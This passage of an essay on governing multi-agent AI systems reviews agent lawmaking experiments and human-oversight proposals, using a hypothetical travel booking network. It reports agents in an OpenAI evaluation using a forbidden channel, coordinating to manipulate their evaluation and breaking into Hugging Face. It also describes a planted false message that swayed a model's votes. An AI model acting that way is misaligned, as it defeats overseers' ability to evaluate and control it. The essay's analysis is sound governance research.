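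Unforeseen cases are harder, because nobody has written a condition for them. Like the written clause, the pseudocode above requires a refund only after a cancellation, not after a long delay. A seller that noticed this could avoid refunds by postponing unwanted flights by a year instead of cancelling them. A panel reading an ordinary clause might well treat a year's delay as a cancellation, but the program would do so only after somebody changed it. If the seller postponed ten flights a week, with 150 passengers on each, nearly 13,000 travellers would be waiting for refunds by the end of the sixty-day comment period.

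Control of the checker can matter more than the wording of the rules. The refund rule depends on a "payment on record", so whoever keeps that record could make firm B look honest or dishonest. A public manifest and its digest let firms confirm that nobody has altered the rules, but don't prove that the evidence is true or that the program running on the steward's computers follows the manifest. Firms also have to trust whoever keeps the log, unless other firms hold copies to compare it with.

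In the Cournot market, outputs and prices were public, so anyone with the manifest and the program could have repeated the Oracle's calculations. Refunds, however, go through private bank accounts. Firms A and B could both sign a receipt for each payment, but the receipt would be missing in the cases they disputed. The network could ask their banks for confirmation, but that would give the banks a role in enforcement and reveal more about each firm's business.

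Several members could run the checker separately and compare results. This would expose a steward that falsified its own copy, but not an error in software they all shared. Whoever maintains that software could also change the rules unnoticed. If an update counted a payment as made when the seller promised it rather than when the money arrived, firm B could wait months to pay without breaching the refund rule. The published text would still require payment within fourteen days, and its digest would still match. Members could require the same two-thirds vote for changes to the software as for changes to the text, and leave urgent repairs to an emergency procedure like the security team's.

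## What happens when agents write their own rules

In the Cournot market, people wrote the rules and software applied the fines. The travel firms could go further and let their agents draft the refund rules and vote on them. Researchers have tried versions of this since 2025. Agents can write executable laws and sometimes perform better with them, but small changes to the ballot or the instructions can reverse their votes.

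### A fishery with laws in Python

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) gave five agents a shared lake to fish for up to twelve rounds. Each agent needs seven fish a round. If it catches fewer, it draws on its savings, and it starves once they run out. The fish left after each round double, up to the lake's capacity in the next round. A full lake with a capacity of 100 can supply 50 fish a round indefinitely. If the agents take 80, the remaining 20 double to only 40 for the next round.

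After fishing, the agents talk, and each may propose one law as a short Python function. A law can cap catches, set the penalty for exceeding a cap, move resources between agents and a common treasury, or remove an agent from the game. Software first tests the law in a sandbox, which is a copy of the game, and rejects it if it creates resources out of nothing or breaks another fixed limit. The agent that proposed it gets two chances to repair it. The agents then vote after seeing a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects, but not the code. A law that wins a majority runs every round until the agents repeal or amend it.

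In Ostrom's terms, the agents wrote operational rules. Rehm fixed the majority threshold and the sandbox's limits, and no law could change them.

The sandbox tests a law only against the present state of the game, so it can miss errors that appear later. One law topped up the savings of poor agents without taking the money from the treasury. It passed the test because no agent was poor at the time. When an agent later became poor, the software cancelled the payment because it counted as creating resources. A refund rule could fail in the same way if the booking network tested it in a week without cancellations.

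Rehm ran eight models from four developers five times each, for a total of 40 runs per version of the game. In each run, one model played all five agents and wrote the summaries on the ballots. The main measure was the share of runs that reached round twelve without any agent starving. Agents voted out by the others did not count as starved, so a group that expelled four members and kept one alive could still succeed.

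When capacity stayed at 100, the lake could supply 50 fish a round and the agents needed only 35. They reached the end without starvation in 52.5% of runs when they could only talk, and in 75.0% when they could also make laws. Rehm made six such comparisons, which raises the chance that at least one would look significant by luck. After correction for this, the difference was not significant (*p* = .211, compared with .035 before correction).

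The effect of laws also differed by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes in five runs without laws to four with them, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one. GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded every time with or without laws. The experiment gives some reason to think that lawmaking helps when there is enough for everyone, but a larger trial could easily find a smaller effect.

### When the lake cannot feed everyone

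In a second version, the lake's capacity fell to 65, which left just enough fish for the whole game if the agents saved early. Only 5.0% of runs avoided starvation, with or without laws. In the third version, capacity fell to 56. The lake could then supply 28 fish a round, enough for four agents but not five.

Rehm tested three changes to this last version. Some agents received extended reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem at length before it answers. In other runs, one agent was a dictator who could enact any valid law without a vote and could not be removed by any law. In the rest, the treasury started with a reserve of 100 units, which the agents could distribute only by passing a law.

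| Version of the game with too few fish | Runs without starvation | Average survivors at round 12 | Laws enacted per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk only | 0.0% | 0.45 | None |
| Laws by majority vote | 2.5% | 0.45 | 3.7 |
| Majority vote with extended reasoning | 27.5% | 0.82 | 10.6 |
| Dictator | 15.0% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| Majority vote with a reserve | 27.5% | 1.40 | 5.0 |

Extended reasoning and the reserve had the same success rate but worked differently. In all eleven successful runs with extended reasoning, the agents removed members. In ten of the eleven successful runs with the reserve, all five agents survived, because they used the money to cover the shortfall and hardly ever proposed removing anyone. At its lowest capacity, the lake falls seven fish short each round, or 84 over twelve rounds, so 100 units could cover the gap. But only three of the eight models ever succeeded this way.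 The money was not enough if the agents overfished or failed to pass a law for spending it well.

The booking network could create a similar reserve to pay travellers when a seller fails, and might then need fewer votes on suspending sellers. The firms would have to pay into the reserve beforehand, whereas Rehm gave the agents their fund.

The dictator's result is hard to interpret. It was not significantly better than majority voting, and all six successes came from two models. Dictators also enacted slightly fewer laws than majorities did. Rehm points out that a dictator with extended reasoning would be a better test of whether removing the vote helps.

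Agents voting by majority proposed removing members, which could have reduced the demand for fish, but they rarely passed these proposals. Across the three lakes, they made 2,171 valid proposals, about 17% of which would have removed somebody at once. The ballots named the members to be removed. Only 1.6% of these removal proposals passed, compared with 35.4% of proposed catch limits.

Many of those laws also went further than was needed to keep the lake full. In the version with too few fish, removing one agent early could have brought demand down to 28. But 91 of the 118 proposals in that version that named agents to remove would have removed at least two. Agents named for removal voted in favour 6% of the time, compared with 18% for those who would have stayed.

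One of the 91 passed, by three votes to two. It removed four of the five agents, including its author, and three of those four had voted for it. The note in its code described a fair lottery, but the code sorted agents by how many rounds they had been active. Voters saw the names and a summary but not the code, so they could not check how the law selected agents for removal.

Removing a member early may matter too. The group avoided starvation in all seven runs where it first removed a member in the opening three rounds, but in only one of the six where the first removal came in the second half of the game. Rehm treats this as only suggestive, because groups that agreed on a law early may have been doing better anyway.

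### A removal now and a removal later

Some laws would remove an agent only if the stock fell below a set level. While the stock was higher, the sandbox showed no removal, so the ballot listed no victim. Such laws passed more often, and Rehm replayed one to test why.

Mistral Small 4 had written the law during a game. When fish were scarce, the law limited catches and expelled any agent whose last catch and savings totaled less than seven. In one variant, Rehm set the stock level that triggered the law just above the current stock, so the law would expel an agent immediately, and the ballot named that agent. In another, the trigger was a stock of ten, so nothing would happen yet. Agents approved the immediate expulsion on 8.3% of ballots and the deferred one on 54.7%.

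A matching pair of laws protected the same agent instead of expelling it, and agents approved these on 60.1% and 63.0% of ballots. Expelling the agent rather than protecting it therefore lowered support for the immediate law by about 52 percentage points, but for the deferred law by only about eight.

These figures are shares of individual votes, not of laws passed. If five voters decided independently at those rates, a majority would pass the deferred removal about 59% of the time and the immediate one about 0.5% of the time. But copies of one model do not decide independently. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the deferred removal on all 60 ballots and rejected the immediate one on all 60, while GPT-5.4 Nano rejected both almost every time.

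The two variants differed in timing and in whether the ballot named a victim. Rehm separated these in a follow-up with 1,913 usable ballots.

| Share of votes in favour | Ballot does not name the victim | Ballot names the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Removal takes effect immediately | 15.0% | 9.3% |
| Removal takes effect if stock falls later | 55.0% | 33.0% |

Timing affected support more than naming the victim did. Naming the victim mattered mainly when the victim was the voter, where it cut support for a deferred removal from 53.8% to 15.3%. When the victim was someone else, support fell from 56.1% to 50.6%.

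The agents evidently noticed that the deferred law would expel one of them. Rehm tested whether they had missed this by replacing the summary with the full code, including the line that removes an agent. Support fell for both laws, to 4.2% for the immediate removal and 35.4% for the deferred one, but the gap between them remained. In the deferred case, two thirds of voters who saw the summary mentioned the removal when explaining their vote, as did 80% of those who saw the code.

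A better explanation may be that the two laws really are different choices. A deferred law expels somebody only if conditions worsen, which may never happen. In Rehm's games, 28 of the 31 enacted laws that named a victim led to a removal or preceded one in the same run, compared with 24 of the 66 enacted deferred laws. Voters who accept a risk of expulsion more readily than a certainty may therefore not be making a mistake.

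Buchanan and Tullock would have expected part of this result, because people agree more easily on a rule when they do not know whom it will hurt. Suppose the steward wants to suspend firm B for paying refunds late. Firm B would resist a proposal to suspend it today, and sellers that fear being next might too. A proposal to suspend any seller that is late with more than 5% of its refunds next year might pass easily. This second rule is fairer if every seller has time to improve, but less fair if the steward already knows from its records that only firm B will exceed 5%.

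The network could make this harder to hide by testing each proposed law under several possible futures and showing voters which firms it would affect in each. Rehm's results suggest that a firm that saw it would be affected would probably vote against even a necessary rule. Voters should still know whom a rule is likely to exclude, but the network may have to offer the affected firms something in return.

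### One sentence can change the vote

In another test, Rehm asked agents to vote on a law that removed one named agent, and placed different short notes before the same ballot. The test covered 5,760 ballots, with and without extended reasoning. When the lake could not feed everyone and there was no note, agents approved their own removal 34% of the time. A note telling them to put their own survival first lowered the approval rate to 2.5%, and a note about duty to the community raised it to 91%.

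Besides appealing to duty, the second note called it a virtue to have hard laws that remove members, and promised that sacrifice would bring communal survival. Rehm therefore regards its effect as an upper bound for such framing.

Procedure mattered more than harm when agents voted on removing another agent. Support fell by 28 percentage points when agents were told in a note that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning, none of which the proposal had. It fell by only ten points when they were told that the expelled agent would not survive for long. Agents reported a moral concern on more than 90% of ballots under every note, so their stated concern was a poor predictor of their votes.

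The operator usually writes an agent's instructions. If one sentence can move a vote this far, firm B's instructions may affect its agent's vote more than the model it runs on does. The agents' votes would then mostly reflect what their operators wanted, or what the operators wrote without thinking about votes.

False information can have a similar effect. In an exploratory test, Rehm searched for a message that would make Qwen 3.5 Flash approve a removal when there were plenty of fish. The most effective message was presented as an official correction and falsely claimed that the lake was failing, that the victim had agreed to leave and that it would receive support afterwards. Approval rose from 3 to 37 of 40 ballots. The search targeted one model, so the result does not show how easily others would change their votes. Still, agents in the booking network should be able to verify that a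 notice about a vote came from the steward, and they would also need a way to check whether its claims are true.

### Rules from a vote and rules from a search

Agents can vote on their own rules, or somebody outside the group can search for rules that produce good results and impose them. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared the two methods in 180 simulation runs. Each run had two teams of three agents, all running on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. Every ten turns, an overseer eliminated the agent with the lowest contribution, wealth or progress, depending on the game.

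In the voting condition, which Niranjani and colleagues call deliberation, the agents began with no rules. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two amendments, which passed by simple majority. In the other condition, which they call evolution, a language model repeatedly edited a list of rules while a simulation scored each new version. The search ran for thirty rounds, keeping three separate populations of lists and copying the best ones between them every five rounds. The agents then played under the winning list and could not change it.

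The clearest contrast came from a public-goods game. Each of six players receives ten tokens a round and chooses how many to put into a common pool, which the game multiplies by 1.5 and divides equally. If all six contribute everything, each gets 15 tokens. If one contributes nothing while the others give everything, that player gets 22.5 and the others get 12.5. Everyone does better if all contribute than if nobody does, but each player gains by holding back. Players can also spend tokens to punish another player, who loses three tokens for each one spent.

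The other games were a grid where agents gathered materials for team projects and a market where they traded privately held goods. Niranjani and colleagues scored all three games as 0.5 times productivity, plus 0.3 times the share of agents still alive, minus 0.2 times a measure of conflict. They ran each combination ten times.

| Game | No rules | Rules by vote | Rules by search |
|---|---|---|---|
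| Gathering on a grid | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods, pool multiplied by 1.5 | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |
| Public goods, pool multiplied by 1 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| Public goods, pool multiplied by 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The rules found by search clearly won on the grid and in the original public-goods game. In trading, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Niranjani and colleagues suggest that no fixed rule helps much when a good offer depends on what the other side privately wants, which would also be true of much of what travel firms' agents do.

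The last two rows reuse the original game's rules after the payoffs changed. The main rule required players to contribute all ten tokens every round. When the pool shrinks to three quarters of what players put in, following that rule leaves each player with 7.5 tokens instead of the ten they would have by keeping everything. Agents under the old rules scored 0.477, lower than agents with no rules (0.513) and agents that knew the new multiplier and voted on their own rules (0.536).

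This is a clear reason not to freeze rules optimised for one set of conditions. Suppose the booking network searched for the best refund period while sellers rarely cancelled, then made that period permanent. If a year of strikes made cancellations common, the period could become a bad rule that no agent could change. But the experiment does not show that rules found by search must be rigid, because Niranjani and colleagues never repeated the search for the new payoffs or let the agents amend the result. They propose using a search to find the first rules and votes to amend them, but have not tested this.

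### Whether the contest was fair

The search's instructions contained the exact scoring formula, and it received the score and a record of play after each attempt. The voting agents got a summary of how the game was going and a general request to improve survival and productivity. We should expect the search to score higher, because it was told to maximise a score that the voting agents were never given.

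Timing also favoured the search, which had thirty rounds of trial and error that did not count towards the result. Its rules then applied from the first turn, whereas the voters had four rounds of amendments in the public-goods game and played under whatever rules they had adopted so far. Niranjani and colleagues had also switched off the debate stage, so what they call deliberation consisted of agents proposing rules and voting on them immediately, without discussion.

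The method of choosing the winner may have raised the scores further. According to the appendix, the searched rules for each game were those with the highest average score across the ten test runs. Using the same runs to pick the winner and measure its success tends to overstate that success. The gap in the public-goods game is probably too wide for this to explain fully, but the searched rules still had the other advantages.

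An operator that knows exactly what it wants, and can simulate the conditions accurately, may still do better by searching for rules than by asking agents to vote. In the booking network, though, a large part of the dispute would be over what to measure, and whoever decided that would have much of the power that a vote is supposed to share. A score based on the number of completed bookings might favour big sellers, for example, while one based on travellers' losses might favour buyers.

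Niranjani and colleagues base their main conclusion on a difference in punishment rules. The search produced a rule requiring players to spend one token on punishing anyone who contributed less than ten. They report that no voting group proposed such a rule in 30 runs, and argue that groups are reluctant to pass sanctions against their own members.

The evidence is weaker than this suggests. The appendix sorts only the rules that groups had adopted by the end. It leaves out rejected proposals, which matter because Rehm's agents often proposed expulsions and then voted them down. Agents could punish as a separate action only in the ten public-goods runs, although agents on the grid could attack or steal.

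The voters were generally willing to adopt sanctions. In 29 of the 30 runs, they adopted penalties for some authority to apply, such as a smaller share of resources for an agent that contributed too little. But the simulation had no such authority and no software to make the deductions, so the agents had to play without an enforcer. In the Cournot market, where a program did collect the fines, penalties of this kind were associated with much less collusion.

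It is also unclear whether punishment raised the score. If all the players contribute everything until they leave the game, the formula gives about 0.475, and the searched rules scored 0.472. Nearly all the players were evidently following the instruction to contribute, so there was hardly anyone to punish. The appendix defines conflict in this game as the tokens spent on punishment and reports none in any run, although the main text describes the measure as free-riding within a team. The threat of punishment might still have kept players contributing, but testing this would require running the same rules without punishment.

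### A grid with fewer messages

The search method came from an earlier study by several of the same people. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) compared sets of rules in a shorter version of the grid game. Rules that told agents to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249. Rules that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in one attempt scored 0.332, and the rules found by the search scored 0.556, close to the maximum of 0.6.

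The winning list had seven rules in strict order. The first told agents to deposit any material their team needed before doing anything else, and the last told them not to attack unless attacked. Messages made up 62.2% of actions under the helpful, harmless and honest rules, but 0.9% under the rules found by search. Kumar and colleagues argue that agents following the same precise rules can predict one another's actions, so they don't need to discuss them.

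Protocol designers can learn from this finding that precise instructions are valuable. "Refund the buyer within seven days" leaves less to discuss than "treat buyers fairly". The fall in messages may not carry over to firms A and B, because they have private information and conflicting interests, and need messages to make offers and settle disputes.

The comparison with Claude is also less even than it looks. Kumar and colleagues describe Claude's rules as written with knowledge of the objective, but the prompt they print describes the game and omits the scoring formula. It also asks for at most six rules, and Claude had no chance to revise them after seeing the results. The search was unreliable when it used one population of rules instead of three. Its best scores in three such attempts were 0.255, 0.364 and 0.536, so a network that searched only once could end up with poor rules without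 any sign that they were poor.

### Laws that never take effect

*NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) studied how agents argue for laws. The idea came from Suber's Nomic, but the players could not amend the rules of the game. The agents read a short legal dilemma about AI, such as a collision involving a self-driving car. Each agent proposed a law, justified it and voted for one proposal, which could be its own. An agent earned ten points if its law won and five if it tied. Each game lasted five rounds.

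Hota and Jokinen ran ten open models in groups of five copies of the same model and in mixed groups with one agent from each of the ten. In the mixed groups, models voted for their own proposals between 3% and 44% of the time. In the same-model groups, that rate reached 87% for Llama 2 and 74% for Qwen 3. Agents returned a vote to an earlier supporter 45% of the time in the same-model groups and 16% in the mixed ones.

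Part of the difference may come from group size. An agent voting at random would choose its own proposal 20% of the time in a group of five and 10% in a group of ten. The same-model groups also played only one game for each model and dilemma, too few for Hota and Jokinen to run statistical tests.

The high rates of self-voting show that copies of a model do not automatically vote as a bloc. Each copy earned points for its own success, so the copies competed. If firm C started 19 copies of its agent to win a vote, it would probably have to tell them how to vote, though a single line of instructions would be enough.

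Winning a vote in this game is weak evidence that a law is good. As Rehm points out, nobody executes the laws, so no agent suffers from a loophole or has to repair a mistake. Mixed groups failed to choose a winner in 30 of 120 rounds, and DeepSeek-R1, the model that won most often, won 21. Its proposals may have been better laws, or just better at attracting votes. Finding out which would require the agents to operate under the laws they passed.

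### Conventions that nobody voted on

The experiments gave agents either a formal way to make rules or a finished set of rules to follow. The agents in the OpenAI security evaluation of July 2026 had neither, but they developed shared conventions over a channel they were not supposed to use. That August, METR, which tests AI systems, published an independent investigation of the incident.

According to Törnberg, the agents together achieved results that they were unlikely to reach alone. Some of their shared aims also went beyond the tasks OpenAI had set. They organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluation, and they broke into Hugging Face to learn how the evaluation worked.

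Törnberg connects this to a finding from the sociology of organisations that everyday practice can diverge from formal structure. It also fits Frey and colleagues' warning about informal drift. A convention spread if other agents found it useful and adopted it, without any agent having to propose a law or win a majority.

Something similar could go unnoticed in the booking network. Suppose selling agents learn that buyers' agents stop asking for a refund after three polite refusals. The sellers might all begin to refuse three times, even though firms B and C never agreed to this and the refund clause hasn't changed. A record of votes wouldn't show the new practice, so the steward would have to look at what agents do, for example by comparing the number of refunds due with the number paid.

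One incident cannot show how often agents develop such conventions, or which conditions make them likely. It also involved agents run by a single company in one evaluation. Agents working for rivals would have more reason to keep discoveries to themselves, though sellers that all want to pay fewer refunds could still gain by sharing theirs.

### From six agents to a hundred firms

Niranjani and colleagues used one model throughout, and Rehm used one model in each run. In both studies, the game gave the agents similar goals and a similar reason to avoid elimination. The travel firms' agents would run on different models, hold private information and follow instructions written to serve different owners. Rehm's notes changed approval by almost 90 percentage points, so the votes in his fishery are weak evidence of how firm B's agent would vote on a seven-day refund.

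The agents also had nowhere else to go. Expulsion from the lake ended an agent's game, while a suspended seller can still sell through its own website or join a rival network. Firms with alternatives might accept strict rules more readily, since losing a vote would not ruin them, but they might also threaten to leave whenever a vote went against them.

None of these experiments let agents change the voting threshold, decide who could make proposals or rewrite the limits on what a law could do. The results therefore cover rules like the refund period but not the powers that matter most in the charters of MCP and A2A. A group of agents that writes sensible catch limits might still give one member all the power if its rules allowed that. Rehm lists agenda control, private ballots and constitutional amendment among the things still to test.

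The findings about procedure are more likely to carry over. A sandbox that tests a law only under current conditions will miss some errors, no matter who wrote the law. A ballot that lists only immediate effects will leave out a firm that the law excludes next year. Voters may respond differently to these gaps, but the gaps come from the software and the ballot, so a steward can fix them without knowing how voters will respond.

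A more realistic test would give each agent its own operator and instructions, mix the models, let members leave with a penalty and allow votes on the voting rule itself. Operators need to be included because a firm that dislikes how its agent voted can rewrite the instructions before the next ballot, and none of the simulated groups had anyone who could do this. The test would not be very expensive by research standards, since Niranjani and colleagues needed roughly 500 hours of model running time for all their simulations.

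## Which decisions should stay with people, and with which people

Agents can draft, test and vote on rules, so the travel firms have to decide what they should not hand over. In November 2026 Törnberg proposed that people must keep authority over the group's purposes and over which risks are acceptable. Within those limits, agents can work without asking permission for each decision. His reasons are that institutions shape what a group achieves, so the same agents can produce different results under different rules, and that agents working together can develop aims nobody assigned to them.

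One of his examples is research funding. A grant committee usually judges at the same time whether a problem matters, whether the proposed method is sound and whether the applicant can carry it out. Törnberg would have human-governed bodies choose the goals and reward independently checked progress, while agents choose the hypotheses and methods. In the booking network, people might decide that travellers should get refunds quickly and that the network may lose no more than €50,000 a month to fraud. Agents would then work out how to check the payments.

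### Testing the argument

The claim that rules shape outcomes has some experimental support. In the Cournot market, the same models colluded much less under fines than under a written ban, although the agents facing fines also received extra advice. Törnberg reports no results of his own but proposes giving groups of agents the same models, tasks and resources, and varying only the rules.

His evidence of drifting aims, the intrusion into Hugging Face, shows only that drift is possible. The booking network may have a more ordinary problem. If firm B's agents delay refunds because firm B wants them to, their aims have not drifted. Keeping people in charge does not help firm A if those people are firm B's managers.

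Even if both claims are true, they don't establish which people should be in charge. Törnberg accepts this and says that human authority must itself be accountable to the people it affects. He also points out that an experiment can show whether agents follow an objective, but not whether the objective is legitimate.

Purposes are also hard to separate from methods. Suppose people tell the agents to reduce refund disputes, and the agents lengthen the complaint form from five questions to forty. Disputes fall because travellers give up. The agents chose only a method, but they changed who ends up with the money. Törnberg warns that rewarding progress towards a goal can encourage this kind of narrow optimisation. People would therefore need the right to reopen a choice of method when it shifts costs from one group to another.

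### Whether reviewers can keep up

Giving people authority over risks does little good if they approve whatever reaches them. Törnberg's warning that agents may outpace scrutiny applies here too, but he does not test how well human reviewers keep up.

Suppose the agents of 100 firms submit 20 proposed changes per firm each week to a panel of five people who each work 35 hours. The panel has 175 hours to review 2,000 proposals, or just over five minutes for each. If a proper review takes one person an hour, the panel can review fewer than 9% of the proposals and must either reject the rest or approve them unread.

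The panel could instead choose 100 proposals at random and spend an hour and three quarters on each. If 20 of the 2,000 were harmful, it would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one. Finding one might alert it to a problem, but on average it would miss 19 of the 20. Sampling is therefore suitable only for changes the network can easily reverse.

Törnberg suggests a different remedy for journals, in which operators would earn credits by reviewing other people's work and spend them when they submit their own. This would link the supply of reviews to the number of submissions, but he concedes that it could lead to superficial reviews, collusion or barriers to newcomers. It also wouldn't guarantee that any person reads the work, since an operator could have its agents write the reviews.

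Limiting the number of proposals is simpler. If each firm could submit one proposal a quarter, the panel would receive about eight a week and have more than 20 hours for each. Small firms with unusual problems would have to wait, but the limit would not have to apply to everyday decisions that agents make within existing rules.

The network should also check whether the panel actually reviews the proposals it signs. Törnberg suggests testing research institutions with manuscripts that contain known errors. An auditor could likewise slip 20 proposals with planted flaws into the panel's work each year. If the panel approved 15 of them, its signature on a real proposal would be little evidence that the proposal was sound.

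### Industry foundations

Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper in which Shruti Rajagopalan examines two thousand years of legal personality for nonhuman entities, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. In every case, she argues, the law worked through human officeholders it could locate, question, prosecute and replace. Her argument is a reason to ask who could remove the people with final authority over a network. Because agents trade internationally, how far that authority reaches across borders also matters.

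The case for industry foundations is that the engineers who run a protocol are the first to learn what is going wrong with it, and a rule has no effect until they build software that follows it. A foundation also doesn't need a treaty to set rules across borders. Once firms in Portugal and Brazil adopt the same specification, their agents can trade under it.

Foundations are weak when it comes to removing decision-makers. At the Agentic AI Foundation, for example, each leading company replaces its own representative, and outsiders can remove nobody. Foundations also offer little to people who never joined. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, notes that private registration schemes can manage relations only between the parties to a transaction and among their own members. The traveller who wants a refund is a customer of the network but not a member,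 and a hotel cleaner who loses a shift because an agent cancelled fifty rooms is neither a customer nor a member.

Hadfield also describes a "democratic deficit" when companies and industry-led standards bodies decide how much risk is acceptable. She thinks the deficit matters less in fields like food safety, where people understand the risks well. With AI, the industry would be making a new and disputed choice on everyone's behalf.

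### Public law and regulators

Hadfield argues that governments should first build legal infrastructure, the institutions and procedures that produce rules and put them into effect. This would include a public register of agents, and the law would require anyone dealing with an agent to check that its registration was valid. If a firm's agent broke the law, the authority could revoke the agent's registration, and other firms' software would not trade with it. The authority would not need access to the firm's computers, because the firm's customers would enforce the decision.

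Requiring agents to register gives a government some power over foreign operators, since an unregistered agent could not lawfully sell to its residents. That power depends on the size of the market. If registration costs an operator €1 million a year, it will probably register in a country where it earns €5 million, but leave one where it earns €200,000. Small countries would do better to recognise a shared register. Hadfield reports in *AI safety and governance* that she is working with the International Dialogues on AI Safety on global legal infrastructure.

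Hadfield proposes a similar register for the most advanced models, and a government could also use the register to shut a model down. But if 40 of the hundred travel firms used one model, suspending it would stop all 40 from trading, including firms that had done nothing wrong. The authority would need milder options, such as barring the model from making payments while letting it answer questions.

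Governments also lack technical knowledge, much of which is held by the companies they would regulate. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that a government set the required outcome, such as a maximum share of refunds that sellers may pay late, and license competing private regulators to turn it into technical requirements. Each company would choose one of these regulators. Public officials who answer to voters would still decide how much harm is acceptable.

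Companies might choose the most lenient regulator. The government could withdraw that regulator's licence, but it would first have to notice the leniency, which takes some of the expertise the scheme was meant to supply. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that would be choosing a regulator. That is a reason to ask who would pay the private regulators and who would check them, though it does not make the argument wrong.

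The United States has so far taken a milder approach to agents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, launched a programme on agent standards in February 2026. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the programme will produce voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards, help remove barriers between protocols, and research how agents prove their identity. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, runs the programme (FedScoop, *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices*).

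The programme began by asking for comments on agent security by 9 March and on identity and authorisation by 2 April. NIST was still working on the subject on 27 October, when it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in its blog series on agent identity. A blog post is not a standard, and even a finished guideline would bind firm B only if a law or contract referred to it.

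American voters can influence NIST through the President, who appoints its director with the Senate's consent, but travellers elsewhere have no such influence. The programme's stated aims include "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", which may make other governments reluctant to treat its guidelines as neutral.

### Users and open protocols

Another approach would give users of agents more control. Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web*, want identity, permissions, evidence and rulings to travel with an agent from one platform or country to another. No single authority would control all of these. Disputes would go to decentralised arbitration that could keep up with the agents, and insurers would price the risk that an agent causes harm.

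Chaffer and colleagues compare agents to ships. Maritime law has long held ships liable in their own right, because their owners may be far away, numerous or unknown. The comparison is limited because an agent's operator can make another agent overnight, while the owner of a seized ship can't replace it that way.

Chaffer and colleagues propose "soulbound" credentials, which nobody can transfer to another agent, to stop operators from discarding a bad record. Firm B could not sell its agent's good record or move it to a different agent. But it could still start a new agent under a new identity unless someone linked both identities to firm B. Whoever made that link would be the sort of central registrar that the design is meant to avoid.

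Users can remove their own agents. A traveller who distrusts firm A's agent can withdraw its permission to spend her money, wherever the agent runs. She cannot use that right to change the refund period or dismiss the people who maintain the protocol. Her influence on the maintainers depends on whether she and others can leave the network.

Frey and colleagues found a setting where leaving works well. Thousands of amateurs run their own servers for the video game Minecraft, and most have complete control over the rules. Players rarely have a formal say, but a server with bad rules or too many vandals soon loses them to another. Frey and colleagues suggest leaving works here because moving is easy, players leave little of value behind, and they do not all need to be on one server. The booking network differs on the last two points, since sellers have records to lose and buyers need to be where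 the sellers are.

Chaffer and colleagues also acknowledge that if countries have different liability rules, operators may move to the country that suits them best. Portable identities would help a court recognise firm B's agent after such a move, but the court would still need some power over firm B or its assets.

### The people affected

Democratic bodies have a different claim to authority, which is that people should have a say in the rules they have to live with. Frey and colleagues argue that an institution is meaningfully participatory only if everyone in it has some way to influence how its rules change. They distinguish this from suggestion boxes and non-binding polls, which can make people feel included without giving them any power.

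They examined cryptocurrencies, Minecraft and METRC, a system that tracks legal cannabis in Colorado. They chose these cases because they knew the fields and because the three differ so much, so the results illustrate their argument but do not test it.

METRC most resembles the booking network, because businesses have to use it to trade. Its designers had tracked food and medicines within single supply chains, and they assumed a whole new industry would work much the same way. After the launch, growers could not get enough electronic tags, the database was often unavailable, and new products did not fit the system's categories. Colorado's regulators then held meetings with growers, retailers and technologists. One result was a new interface that let businesses connect their own software to METRC. The system became more stable, and twelve other states adopted it.

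The meetings probably helped, because the users knew about problems that the designers had missed. But Frey and colleagues have no similar system without meetings for comparison, and some of the faults might have disappeared anyway as the engineers gained experience. The regulators also kept the power to make the final decision. Frey and colleagues don't list cannabis buyers among the participants, and travellers could easily be missing from the booking network's meetings too.

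People may also not use their right to take part. Frey and colleagues distinguish having rules for change from having many people use them, but they do not study why people stay away. One likely reason is the time it takes. Suppose a proposal would cost the owner of the small hotel €2,000, and opposing it would take 20 hours that she values at €30 each. Her time is worth €600, so opposing the proposal makes sense only if it raises the chance of defeat by at least 30 percentage points, and one participant among a hundred rarely has that much influence. Colorado's growers had a stronger reason to attend, since they could not trade lawfully without the system.

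If the network paid her €500 to take part, an improvement of five points would be enough. The network could also choose an assembly of travellers, hotel staff and small sellers by lot, and pay them to study a few important proposals. Members would serve a fixed term, so no company could keep them in office. An assembly would be slower than a committee of engineers, and its members would need someone to explain the technical issues.

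This kind of body is the hardest to extend across borders, because someone has to decide who counts as affected before anyone can vote. If the assembly's seats were proportional to bookings, residents of rich countries would hold most of them. If each country had the same number of seats, a few thousand travellers in one country could have as many as several million in another. National legislatures avoid this problem by representing only their own residents, but Frey and colleagues argue that Colorado's legislature could not have adjusted METRC quickly enough for a new market.

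People affected by agents are often absent when experts discuss these questions. According to AI Frontiers, an August 2026 workshop on agent infrastructure brought together 25 leaders from universities, AI companies, standards and regulatory bodies, and industry. Consumers and small businesses are not mentioned in that description.

| Final authority | Who could remove the decision-makers | What happens across borders |
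|---|---|---|
| Industry foundation | Mostly the companies that appointed them | Its rules apply wherever firms adopt them |
| Legislature and regulator | Voters, directly or through ministers | It can deny foreign agents access to its market |
| Users of open protocols | Users can dismiss their own agents, but not the protocol's maintainers | Records move with the agent if others recognise them |
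| Assembly of those affected | Nobody needs to, if members serve one short term | Somebody must decide which people it represents |

Each candidate is strongest on a different kind of decision, which is a reason to divide authority between them.

### Building institutions early

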